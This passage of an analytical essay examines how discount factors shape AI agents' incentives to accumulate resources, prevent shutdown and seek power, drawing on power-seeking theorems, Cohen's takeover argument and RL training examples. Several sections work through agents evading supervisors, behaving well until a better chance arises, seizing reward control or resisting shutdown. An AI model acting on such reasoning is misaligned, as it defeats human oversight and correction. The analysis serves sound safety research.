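This rises while 3/t is above δ and falls afterwards, so it peaks at t = 3/δ. The peak is at year 300 for a discount rate of 1% a year and at year 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

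An agent that had to convert all its resources into reward on a single date would choose the peak. At a discount rate of 1%, an agent that instead earned reward every year in proportion to its resources would expect about 95% of its total discounted reward within the first 775 years, so it would sacrifice very little now for anything much later.

The agent might well keep expanding after year 300. At year 1,000, a new star system that returns the resources used to reach it within a century is still worth reaching, because exponential weights depend only on the delay between a decision and its payoff. Even 300 years is a long horizon for anyone in the agent's way, since a sphere with a radius of 300 light years contains several hundred thousand stars. But the calculation does show that a low discount rate doesn't always make an agent plan for the end of the universe.

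Only an agent with almost no discounting would care about everything it could reach. The reachable region is finite because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and carries distant galaxies away faster than anything can follow. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 70,000 times the mass of a single supercluster of galaxies.

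### Goals that more resources do not help

Many goals don't require unlimited resources. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.99 and R = 1.05 gets a reward equal to its spending, but only up to 10 units per step. Without the limit, it would postpone spending forever, but now it waits only 15 steps, while its wealth grows from 100 to 208 units. It spends about 8 units at the next step and 10 at every step after that. Its wealth then stays at 210 because growth replaces what it spends.

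An agent with a limited goal can still have reason to save a great deal. Ramsey illustrated his undiscounted rule with a made-up scale on which a family reaches bliss at £5,000 a year. Under the rule, a family with £500 should save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. A limited goal removes most of the pressure to accumulate only if it also takes few resources to satisfy.

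Almost any bounded goal requires few resources on the cosmic scale. Sandberg and colleagues observe that civilisations with bounded goals could stay at home and eventually satisfy them with local resources, but add that staying at home is risky if more expansive civilisations are around.

That risk is the best reply to the point about satiable goals, since an agent that already has everything it wants can still lose it. Suppose an agent receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step and faces a 0.1% chance per step that someone stops it. Halving that chance gains about 0.04 units of value for an agent with γ = 0.9 and about 167 units for an agent with γ = 0.999. The patient agent has no use for more reward per step, but it would give up a lot to keep receiving the reward. In an interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast, the AI researcher Michael Cohen makes the same point about a machine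 that has set its own reward to the maximum. The chance of interruption never reaches zero, so the machine can always reduce it further by using more energy.

How far the patient agent goes in reducing risk depends on the resources required. Halving the risk again, to 0.025%, would be worth about 133 units to the agent, and the next halving about 89. If each halving takes ten times the resources of the last, the agent will soon stop. Designers can also reduce this pressure somewhat by giving the agent an objective that doesn't reward it for continuing to run.

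### Savings that may not last

If the agent can't reduce its risk of being stopped, that risk favors spending over accumulating, because it acts like extra discounting. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1.05, wealth shrinks if the chance of being stopped is above about 3.8% per step. Even an agent that doesn't discount should run its wealth down if the chance is above 4.8%.

A risk of losing wealth affects saving differently from a risk of being stopped. Suppose the agent will not be stopped, but at each step there is a 5% chance that it loses half of its savings. With logarithmic reward, it still spends 1% of its wealth per step. The losses make saving less productive, which is a reason to spend more now, but they also make the agent's future poorer, which is an equally strong reason to save more. But its typical wealth after 100 steps is only about 1.5 times what it started with, compared with 48 times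 without the losses.

Ramsey thought the most serious omission from his theory was the possibility of wars and earthquakes. He pointed out that a low interest rate can't account for them properly, because they destroy the savings as well as the interest, so the true return may be negative.

Whether danger makes a patient agent more or less acquisitive therefore depends on how much control it has over its own risks.

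### Quick gains and careful plans

An impatient agent will accumulate quickly if the returns are high enough. In 20 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 increases its wealth 400-fold at R = 1.5, while the agent with γ = 0.99 only doubles its wealth at R = 1.05. A single large gain requires even less patience. If an agent can spend 5 units to take over an account that pays it 1,000 units at the next step, it should do so at any γ above 0.005.

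Lowering γ, like setting a short deadline, therefore restrains a slow agent more than a fast one.

A patient agent may also be slower to act, because it has more to lose. Suppose an agent can seize a valuable resource now, with a 10% chance that its supervisors catch it and shut it down permanently. Careful preparation would reduce that chance to 1%. If the agent earns nothing in the meantime, it should be willing to prepare for n steps as long as γⁿ is above 0.90/0.99. At γ = 0.9 it should not wait even one step. At γ = 0.99 it should wait up to 9 steps, and at γ = 0.9999 up to 953.

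Bostrom made a similar argument about humanity's future in 2003. Every year of delay in settling space wastes an enormous amount of energy, but someone who cares equally about all future lives should worry far more about extinction than about delay. For a future lasting a billion years, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of losing it is worth a delay of about 10 million years.

This caution has good and bad effects for people dealing with a patient agent. The agent won't attempt a takeover that is likely to fail, and it may accept a reliable bargain that gives it a modest share. But it can also behave well for a long time while it waits for a better opportunity. An impatient agent that wanted the same resource would be more likely to try too early and reveal itself.

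### Long-term planning agents

This difficulty is central to *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). The article is about reinforcement learning agents that plan over long horizons far better than people do, and more generally about what it calls long-term planning agents. The host of the Center for AI Policy podcast quotes its definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

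Cohen and colleagues argue that if people can withhold reward from an advanced agent that maximises reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process of giving reward when it gets the chance. This argument doesn't depend on compounding wealth. They add that testing is unlikely to reveal the problem in a sufficiently capable agent, because either the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape, which is dangerous, or the agent recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. They propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

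According to a press release about the article, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested* (2024), the researchers did not believe any AI system in April 2024 was capable enough to pose an existential danger, and they found it very hard to predict when one would be.

Cohen set out the argument's assumptions on the Center for AI Policy podcast. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it must act rationally under uncertainty. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with its own reward signal would bring it high reward, and it must not lose too much by experimenting with that signal. A successful takeover must also be possible. These conditions are demanding, but they do not require resources to keep growing or the agent's goal to be insatiable. Most of the objections to the accumulation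 version, including slow expansion and satiable goals, therefore do not apply to this argument.

Cohen also accepts that the definition of a long-term planning agent does not by itself imply harm. In theory, some of these agents would be "not only benign but magnificent". He argues for a ban because nobody yet knows how to identify or build them.

A rule based on long horizons would still miss an agent that plans only a few days ahead, yet such an agent could have reason to seize control of its reward if it could do so within those days. Cohen's own proposal for a short-horizon agent, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI, combines the short horizon with physical isolation. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only the reward in the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. Anything the agent causes outside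 the room comes too late to affect that reward, so it has no reason to influence the outside world. Cohen concedes that the arrangement would be inconvenient for an agent that has to interact with the economy at high speed.

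## What power-seeking theorems say about the discount factor

The argument for accumulation begins with the claim that more resources help with almost any goal. Several researchers have tried to prove this, or something close to it, for idealised agents. Their power-seeking theorems describe situations in which most possible goals would lead an agent to keep its options open, avoid being shut down or take resources. Some hold at any discount factor, but the ones that apply most widely assume an agent that discounts little or not at all.

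### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, on average, if its goal were random. In the early version of their paper, each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution between 0 and 1. For every possible set of rewards, they take the best discounted score the agent could get from its present state, and they average these scores. If the average best score is V and the average reward is m, then

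power = (1 − γ)/γ × (V − m)

Subtracting m removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the multiplier turns the remaining total into a weighted average reward per step. Power therefore lies between 0 and 1.

In one of their examples, state A leads straight to a choice between two end states, where the agent then stays forever. State B leads to a one-step wait and then to a choice among three end states. If a reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of n rewards averages n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two end states and 3/4 for three. State A's power is therefore 2/3 at every γ. For state B, the wait gives an average reward of 1/2 and carries a share 1 − γ of the weight, so its power is

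(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

This is above 2/3 only if γ is above 2/3. An agent with γ = 0.5 has less power in state B than in state A, and an agent with γ = 0.9 has more.

Gaining options by waiting thus has a break-even discount factor, as building a tool does. Extra options also bring diminishing returns, because the best reward can't exceed 1. If a wait of n steps led to an unlimited number of end states, the agent's power before the wait would be 1/2 + γⁿ/2, which exceeds its power at state A only if γⁿ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.9 the wait can last at most 10 steps, and at γ = 0.99 at most 109.

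### Power in a maze

Suppose an agent in a maze can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell at each step. When γ is close to 0, its power depends almost entirely on how many cells it can occupy next. Its power is about 2/3 at a dead end, where it has two choices, 3/4 in a corridor, where it has three, and 4/5 at a junction of three corridors, where it has four. The junction's location in the maze has almost no effect on the agent's power there.

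In simulated mazes, power follows this local pattern at γ = 0.01. At γ = 0.99, it is highest in a few central cells that are not very far from any other cell. This doesn't necessarily mean that patient agents would compete for those cells.

However, the differences between cells are tiny at high γ and disappear as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent loses little by starting in a bad position and walking to a better one. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction, its power in them differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ. That is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

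Large differences in power at high γ come from moves the agent can't reverse, such as going through a door that locks behind it. Being shut down is an extreme case.

### From γ = 0 to γ near 1

A state can offer more power than another without being the best choice more often. At γ = 0, a junction has more power than a dead end, but an agent choosing between them considers only the reward it gets on arrival. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so neither move is best more often across all possible goals. The same is true at any γ in environments where the discount factor never changes the best policy.

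As γ approaches 1, the time it takes to reach an end state stops mattering, and actions that leave more end states within reach are best for more goals. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an eleven-state world from a standard AI textbook. The agent can stay in any state forever, and one state represents shutdown. With independent random rewards, each state is equally likely to be the best place to stay, so a patient agent should avoid shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions. Adding states brings the fraction closer to 1.

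They also consider an agent that will be shut down unless it prevents this. They conclude that the same 10/11 of agents would take preventive action, "no matter how complex" the action was. This conclusion depends on γ being extremely close to 1, because otherwise much of the total discount weight would fall on the time steps that a long effort takes.

Suppose an agent can prevent its shutdown by taking n steps with random rewards, after which it can go straight to the best of ten end states. If it accepts shutdown, it gets a single random reward repeated at every step. When rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the share of reward functions that favour preventing shutdown equals the average value of preventing it, which is 1/2 + (10/11 − 1/2)γⁿ.

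| Length of prevention | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 55% | 83% | 90% |
| 200 steps | 50% | 55% | 83% |

At γ = 0.9, preventing shutdown is no more attractive on average than accepting it if prevention takes 200 steps, because the agent gives almost no weight to anything that happens afterwards. At γ = 0.999, most reward functions still favour preventing shutdown.

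### What holds at every discount factor

The early theorems cover only the two extremes of γ. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* calls unlimited farsightedness "a pretty unrealistic assumption" and sketches a way to cover the values in between. In its example, a character called Frank can first collect a red or a blue gem. The blue gem leads to the same choices as the red gem and some extra ones.

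If a reward function makes red the better start, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that makes blue better. Blue is therefore best at least as often as red, and its extra choices can only help. This argument works at every γ between 0 and 1. If the blue side contained two separate copies of the red side, blue would be at least twice as likely as red to be best.

Turner and colleagues develop this idea in the final version of their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), and no longer require rewards to be independent draws from one distribution. They start with any reward function, consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many arrangements favour each action. They call an action best for "most" reward functions if it wins or ties this count for every starting reward function.

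The copy has to match step by step, so every course of events that starts with one action must correspond to one that starts with the other and reaches the matching states at the same times. States A and B fail this test because the wait delays all of B's end states by a step. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these symmetries are "hard-to-satisfy".

Under average reward, how long the agent takes to arrive doesn't matter, so only the patterns it can settle into need to match. B's three end states then contain a copy of A's two. Many more environments meet this weaker condition, which Turner and colleagues use to argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies can only stay on the "game over" screen, whereas one who survives can still reach thousands of other end states. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore favour staying alive,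 including many unrelated to its usual score.

An eight-state example from their paper shows how much the move to average reward matters. From its starting state, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has an entrance state, which the agent passes through once, and two inner states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either inner state forever.

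Suppose two of the eight states have a reward of 0 and the other six have a reward of 1. There are 28 ways to place the zeros:

- At any γ between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal and going right is not in 7 of them. The reverse is true in 6.
- Under average reward, shutting down is optimal and going right is not in only 1. The reverse is true in 7.

Most of the difference comes from a reward of zero at the entrance to the right-hand room. The agent loses one step of reward there, which is enough to make shutdown better if shutdown gives 1 at every step. Under average reward, losing a single step makes no difference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the theorem as favouring both rooms over shutdown at every γ, but this example shows that the claim is too strong.

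Even γ = 0.9999 doesn't bring the counts closer to those for average reward. The agent can get a long-run reward of 1 per step either way, so the single lost step breaks the tie. Exact ties like this have probability zero when rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, as in the early version.

| Discount factor | What Turner and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| γ = 0 | With independent random rewards, no action is more likely than another to be best |
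| Any γ between 0 and 1 | Most rearrangements of rewards favour keeping options open, if those options contain an exact copy of the alternative |
| γ approaching 1 | With independent random rewards, an agent is more likely to end up in a larger set of end states than in a smaller one |
| Average reward | Most rearrangements of rewards favour larger sets of long-run outcomes, and so usually favour avoiding shutdown |

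Turner and colleagues prove that if an action leads to strictly more power under average reward, it also does so at every γ close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. State B overtakes state A at γ = 2/3, but if the wait lasted 100 steps, γ would have to be above 0.996.

None of these theorems shows that patient agents gather resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They caution that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and that trained agents are rarely optimal in complex ones.

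The option that gives an agent more power can also be suboptimal for most of its possible goals. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have any of three goals. Option X scores 1, 1 and 0 on them, and option Y scores 0.9, 0.9 and 1. X is best for two of the three goals, but Y has the higher average and so gives more power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment of this kind, in which seeking power would be a detour for most reward functions.

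### An agent that values only the final state

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly, in a universe made up of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions produce more resources. The agent decides when to halt, and its score depends only on the value of the final state, summed over all regions.

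"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it never uses up the resources put into it and at some point yields extra. Its example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate more. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region and has a cheap lunch available there. If the cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent would otherwise leave idle, at least one optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If the extra resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan does so. This last result also holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

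Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as simple. The theorems don't penalize an agent for taking time, so it should spend a million steps gathering resources if doing so improves the final state by 1%. If its score were instead multiplied by γ for every step before it halted, spending even 1,000 steps for the same 1% improvement would be worthwhile only if γ were above about 0.99999.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main example, the Bit Universe, can be used to test how far discounting would restrain the agent. Each region of this universe is a set of bits. In each region, the agent can burn one bit per step, which permanently disorders the bit and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy there to flip another bit. Suppose the agent's own region starts with 1,000 zeros, and the agent wants as many 1s there as possible. People live in a neighbouring region of 1,000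 ordered bits, which the agent doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan burns all of the neighbouring bits or all but one.

If the final score shrank by 1% for each step before halting, the agent should stop after about 100 steps and leave roughly 900 of the neighbouring bits alone. If it instead received a reward at every step equal to the number of 1s in its own region, burning a neighbouring bit would raise its later rewards without delaying any of them, so it should continue until its region was full, at any γ above 0. Discounting therefore restrains the agent only when taking resources delays something it values.

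Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes the agent as maximising an undiscounted total over all time steps, but the original model counts only the final state. If instead every step counted equally and the number of steps were fixed, the agent could lose some reward on each step it spent gathering resources, and a small enough gain late in the run would no longer justify that loss.

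Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to argue that powerful machines would not leave people alone just because there is far more energy elsewhere. They argue that an agent with no interest in people would take the Earth's resources as well, unless extracting them used more resources than it yielded. They estimate that sunlight alone supplies around 10 million joules per square metre of land per day. By the same reasoning, the agent would prefer trade only while it gained more by trading than by taking.

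Discounting doesn't obviously weaken this answer. An agent that starts on Earth can reach the biosphere sooner than the asteroid belt, so discounting would make it favour the resources that people depend on.

Thorstad replies that it is unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. The model takes the weight on each region as given, so designers could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had argued that a high weight isn't enough, because the agent would rearrange the region to suit its own values, which are unlikely to match what people want. On either view, the threat to people depends on the agent's values, and the theorems show only what follows if those values leave people out or don't match what people want.

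### From most goals to actual agents

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' final theorems. He calls the first "premise shifting". An argument for catastrophe, he says, must show that many agents would pursue something to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, but the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. At most, these behaviors explain why an agent already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop.

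Thorstad points out that power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is equally useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. The usefulness of something also doesn't show how far an agent will go to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

This objection seems right about what the theorems establish, and Turner and colleagues present the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources as a conjecture. The objection is weaker against the simple saving model, which derives accumulation from returns and patience without counting goals, but that model doesn't show that an agent would take resources from anyone.

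Thorstad's second objection is that the threat would be easy to fix. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so most rearrangements of rewards favour entering it, at every γ between 0 and 1.

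Either designers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but he says it undermines the method of counting states, which was also used to conclude that agents avoid shutdown.

In the eleven-state world, the shutdown state could be replaced with 100 dream states. If each dream state has its own independent reward, one of them is the best place to stay for 10/11 of reward functions, so a patient agent would usually enter one. If all 100 share one reward, they count as a single state and are best for only 1/11 of reward functions. The number of states matters only if the agent's goals distinguish between them, and the theorems can't establish whether they do.

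Thorstad's third objection is that the counts help predict an agent's behavior only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would lead it to avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he came close to having the opposite preference. An agent trained on reasonable data might not have come close to having the rearranged values either.

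Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to encourage power-seeking only when nothing else is known about it, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The difficulty depends on how training shapes an agent's goals, which their model leaves out.

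### Power without a complete ranking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that power helps with most goals. He notes that earlier theorems assume agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards, and he drops that assumption. His agents face a finite series of choices and chance events and care about the final outcome. He assumes very little about their goals: some outcomes are better than others, no goal is ruled out, and any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it.

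In this setting, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that lets it do everything another option does and more. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney applies this to survival. By doing nothing, an agent that survives can usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival removes no possibilities and normally adds some.

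Real choices rarely fit these conditions, because most options close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney also compares options after relabelling their outcomes, which covers more cases. But he proves that no ranking of all options by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose.

His proof uses a choice between two ways of influencing the outcome. With ten outcomes, for example, the agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise one's probability to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should rule out the bad one, which guarantees success, because raising the probability of a good outcome would still leave about an 8% chance of failure. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability to 25%, because ruling out another would give it only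 an 11% chance. Which option gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on what it wants.

Discounting can also make agents disagree about this. Suppose one option gives an agent more control over the next ten steps and another gives it more control over the following thousand. An agent with γ = 0.9 puts about 65% of its total weight on the first ten steps, and an agent with γ = 0.999 puts about 1% there. Tarsney leaves out this difference by assuming that a preference about the distant future is at least as likely to be strong as one about the near future.

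Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts with randomly selected desires and finds that they still bias an agent towards actions that leave less to chance and that preserve its present desires. According to Thorstad, the remaining bias is towards preserving options. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might not preserve options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some goals as useful for most agents but doesn't include power among them.

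Tarsney thinks the difficulty of ranking options matters much less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. That chance would attract almost any agent that maximises expected value, unless it already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up a lot to seek power. If even the strongest agents could hope for only modest gains at considerable risk, as is usual for people, we could predict much less from the theorems. He also notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's, because agents who want the same things can all get their way.

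How much an agent should give up for near-absolute power also depends on when that power would arrive. If it were 200 steps away, an agent with γ = 0.9 would place less than a billionth of its total weight on rewards after that point, so it should give up almost nothing to get it. An agent with γ = 0.999 would place about 82% of its weight on those rewards, so the same prospect could justify a large sacrifice.

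## What training does to an agent's horizon

The power-seeking theorems take an agent's discount factor as given. For a trained system, the only explicit discount factor is usually a setting of the training algorithm, and the resulting system may weight time differently.

The training algorithm runs the system through many episodes, scores its behaviour using the discount factor γ, and adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the resulting policy pursues a goal, that goal has its own time weights, which nobody set directly. Training can influence those weights only by scoring behaviour, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training episode get the same score.

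Suppose designers train a workshop agent without discounting, in episodes of 100 steps, and it can start building the tool from step 0. Training could produce an agent that values only output before step 100, or one that values output at any time. Both would start building immediately and score 135, so training can't favour one over the other.

Suppose that in some episodes the tool becomes available only at step 75. The first agent ignores it and scores 100. If the second agent expects the workshop to keep running after step 100, it builds the tool and scores 97.5, so training pushes against its goal. But if the second agent knows that the simulation stops at step 100, it has no reason to build so late either. The two agents then behave identically throughout training and differ only once someone puts them in a workshop that keeps running.

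### γ as a working setting

OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, shows how engineers choose γ in practice. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the system acts 7.5 times per second, which comes to roughly 20,000 steps.

During one training run, OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. According to OpenAI, the longest half-life was half a second in the paper that introduced the run's learning algorithm and 4.4 seconds in the Rainbow paper.

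At the start of a game, a win 45 minutes away keeps only about 0.25% of its weight even at the higher setting, γ = 0.9997, and practically nothing at 0.998. Nobody on the team thought a late win was worth less than an early one. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) states the goal as the highest possible chance of beating professional players. To compensate for the discounting, the team added rewards for things that happen sooner, such as collecting resources. Their γ was a compromise to suit the learning algorithm, like a planning γ set below the objective's.

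Berner and colleagues also tested the effect of longer horizons. They took a skilled agent trained with an effective horizon of 180 seconds, a half-life of about two minutes, and continued its training with various horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. They started with a skilled agent because they didn't expect a beginner to plan that far ahead, so the result may not hold early in training.

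*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a discount factor γ of 1 − 1/6,300, which gives an effective horizon of 14 minutes. It also reports that the algorithm traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, yet produced a system that could play hour-long games. This probably worked because the system also learned to estimate the value of each situation, and those estimates carry information about later rewards back to earlier steps. The 16-step window was another training setting that did not limit how far ahead the system's behaviour reached.

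The system's play looked patient in some ways and impatient in others. It gave up gold to group together and attack towers, which OpenAI took as a sign that it was optimising over a long horizon. But according to Berner and colleagues, the final version used up resources more readily than people do, and it also used abilities with long recharge times that human players tend to save for a better opportunity. The human players may have been saving too much, since the system beat the world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games.

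### Charging for reasoning

The same question arises for language models that reason before they answer, where each step is a token. In a common training set-up, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* treats undiscounted training as the baseline for such models. This suggests developers often leave reward undiscounted within an episode, though the paper does not survey their practices.

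Without discounting, a correct answer after 5,000 tokens scores the same as one after 500. A model that doubles its reasoning for a tiny gain in accuracy is therefore acting optimally under that objective, even if it looks wasteful to the person paying for the tokens.

A discount factor γ below 1, applied per token, reduces the reward for a correct answer as the reasoning gets longer. Suppose a model can use 400 reasoning tokens and be right 90% of the time, or use 300 and be right 88% of the time. The longer method scores 0.90γ⁴⁰⁰ and the shorter one 0.88γ³⁰⁰, so the longer one scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9998. If both methods were right 90% of the time, the shorter one would score higher at any γ below 1.

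The paper proves that this pattern is general when the only reward is for a correct final answer and the model has a finite set of policies to choose from. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successes take L steps on average, its discounted score for γ near 1 is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

When γ is close enough to 1, differences in p outweigh everything else, and L only breaks ties. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers. How close γ must be depends on the problem and the model.

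To test this, the researchers trained four open models on mathematics problems with and without the discount. The table shows the results for two of them.

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | −22% |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | −37% |
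| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | −37% |
| Phi-4, MINERVA | 28.5% | 29.9% | −43% |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | −33% |

The other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, shortened their answers by 13% to 22% with little loss of accuracy on any test. The large gains on AMC and AIME come from a few dozen problems each, so they are weak evidence that shorter reasoning is better.

The accuracy also matched partly because the researchers looked for the value of γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. When they varied γ on a smaller model, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could also make it less accurate.

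Discounting too much or in the wrong place did more visible damage. A model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so the researchers penalised it for moving far from a recent copy of itself. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers to save tokens.

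A similar discount can apply to searches and other actions. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a research agent that takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and explores more than 200 web addresses. If its final answer is correct, step i of a run with T steps gets the final reward multiplied by γ^(T − i). With γ = 0.95, for example, the first step would get 63% of the reward in a successful 10-step run and 32% in a successful 23-step run. Early actions therefore get more reinforcement when they lead to a correct answer in fewer steps.

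Moonshot AI applies the discount only to correct runs. If the discount also shrank a penalty for wrong answers, the early steps of a wrong run would get a smaller penalty the longer the run lasted, so the agent would have a reason to prolong wrong runs.

Moonshot AI does not give its value of γ or measure the discount's effect separately. Training raised the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from 8.6% to 26.9%, but many other parts of the training could account for that. One of them, a method for discarding unneeded documents from the agent's memory, worked against the discount by leading the agent to take 30% more steps. Moonshot AI says the extra steps improved results by letting the agent gather more information.

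A token budget is another way to limit reasoning. According to Schmid's *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*, a later model, Kimi K2.5, is trained under a budget some of the time so that it uses fewer tokens. A fixed budget works more like a deadline than a discount, because the model isn't penalized for using tokens until it runs out of them.

Both methods discourage long reasoning without reducing the value of late outcomes. A model that has learned to answer in half as many tokens can still recommend actions whose benefits take years to arrive, such as planting an orchard.

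### Patience from short-sighted training

Myopic training sets γ = 0, so each action's score depends only on the immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this does not always produce an agent that ignores the future.

In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a unit to its reward now and takes 1 unit from its reward at the next step:

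| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating thus gives up a little reward now for more later, and it breaks even at a discount factor (γ) of 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, which earns it −0.5 at every step, while an agent that always cooperates earns 0.

A standard learning algorithm with γ = 0 nearly always learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The learning algorithm still gave future rewards no weight, but population-based training selected agents by their current rewards, which were higher for agents that had cooperated earlier.

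Cooperation spread even when the outer algorithm compared the agents after every step, so a longer horizon can't explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it spread because an agent's successive actions are correlated: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to receive the higher payoffs that follow cooperation.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. With γ = 0 and no outer algorithm, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly receives the 0 that follows repeated cooperation and the −0.5 that follows repeated defection, which makes cooperation look better than it is.

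In the experiments with population-based training, an agent's whole policy was a single number that set its chance of defecting. It had no goal and no model of the next step, so it would be a mistake to describe it as caring about the future. Far-sighted behaviour emerged because something in the training process favoured agents whose past actions had benefited them.

The researchers saw a related effect in a simulated news service. A recommender scored points for predicting which articles users would click, and its recommendations also changed what users liked and who kept using the service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The difference in drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers built this influence on users into the simulation, the results show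 how training can exploit it but don't measure how strong it is on real services.

They also tested a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collects the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic training in most versions of the simple tests, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

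By the same reasoning, a company that trains several models myopically and keeps the one that performs best over a month of use has added a month-long horizon to its process. The selection pressure would probably be much weaker than in these experiments, where selection was frequent and the effect grew with the number of learners.

### MONA: one step at a time, with a far-sighted judge

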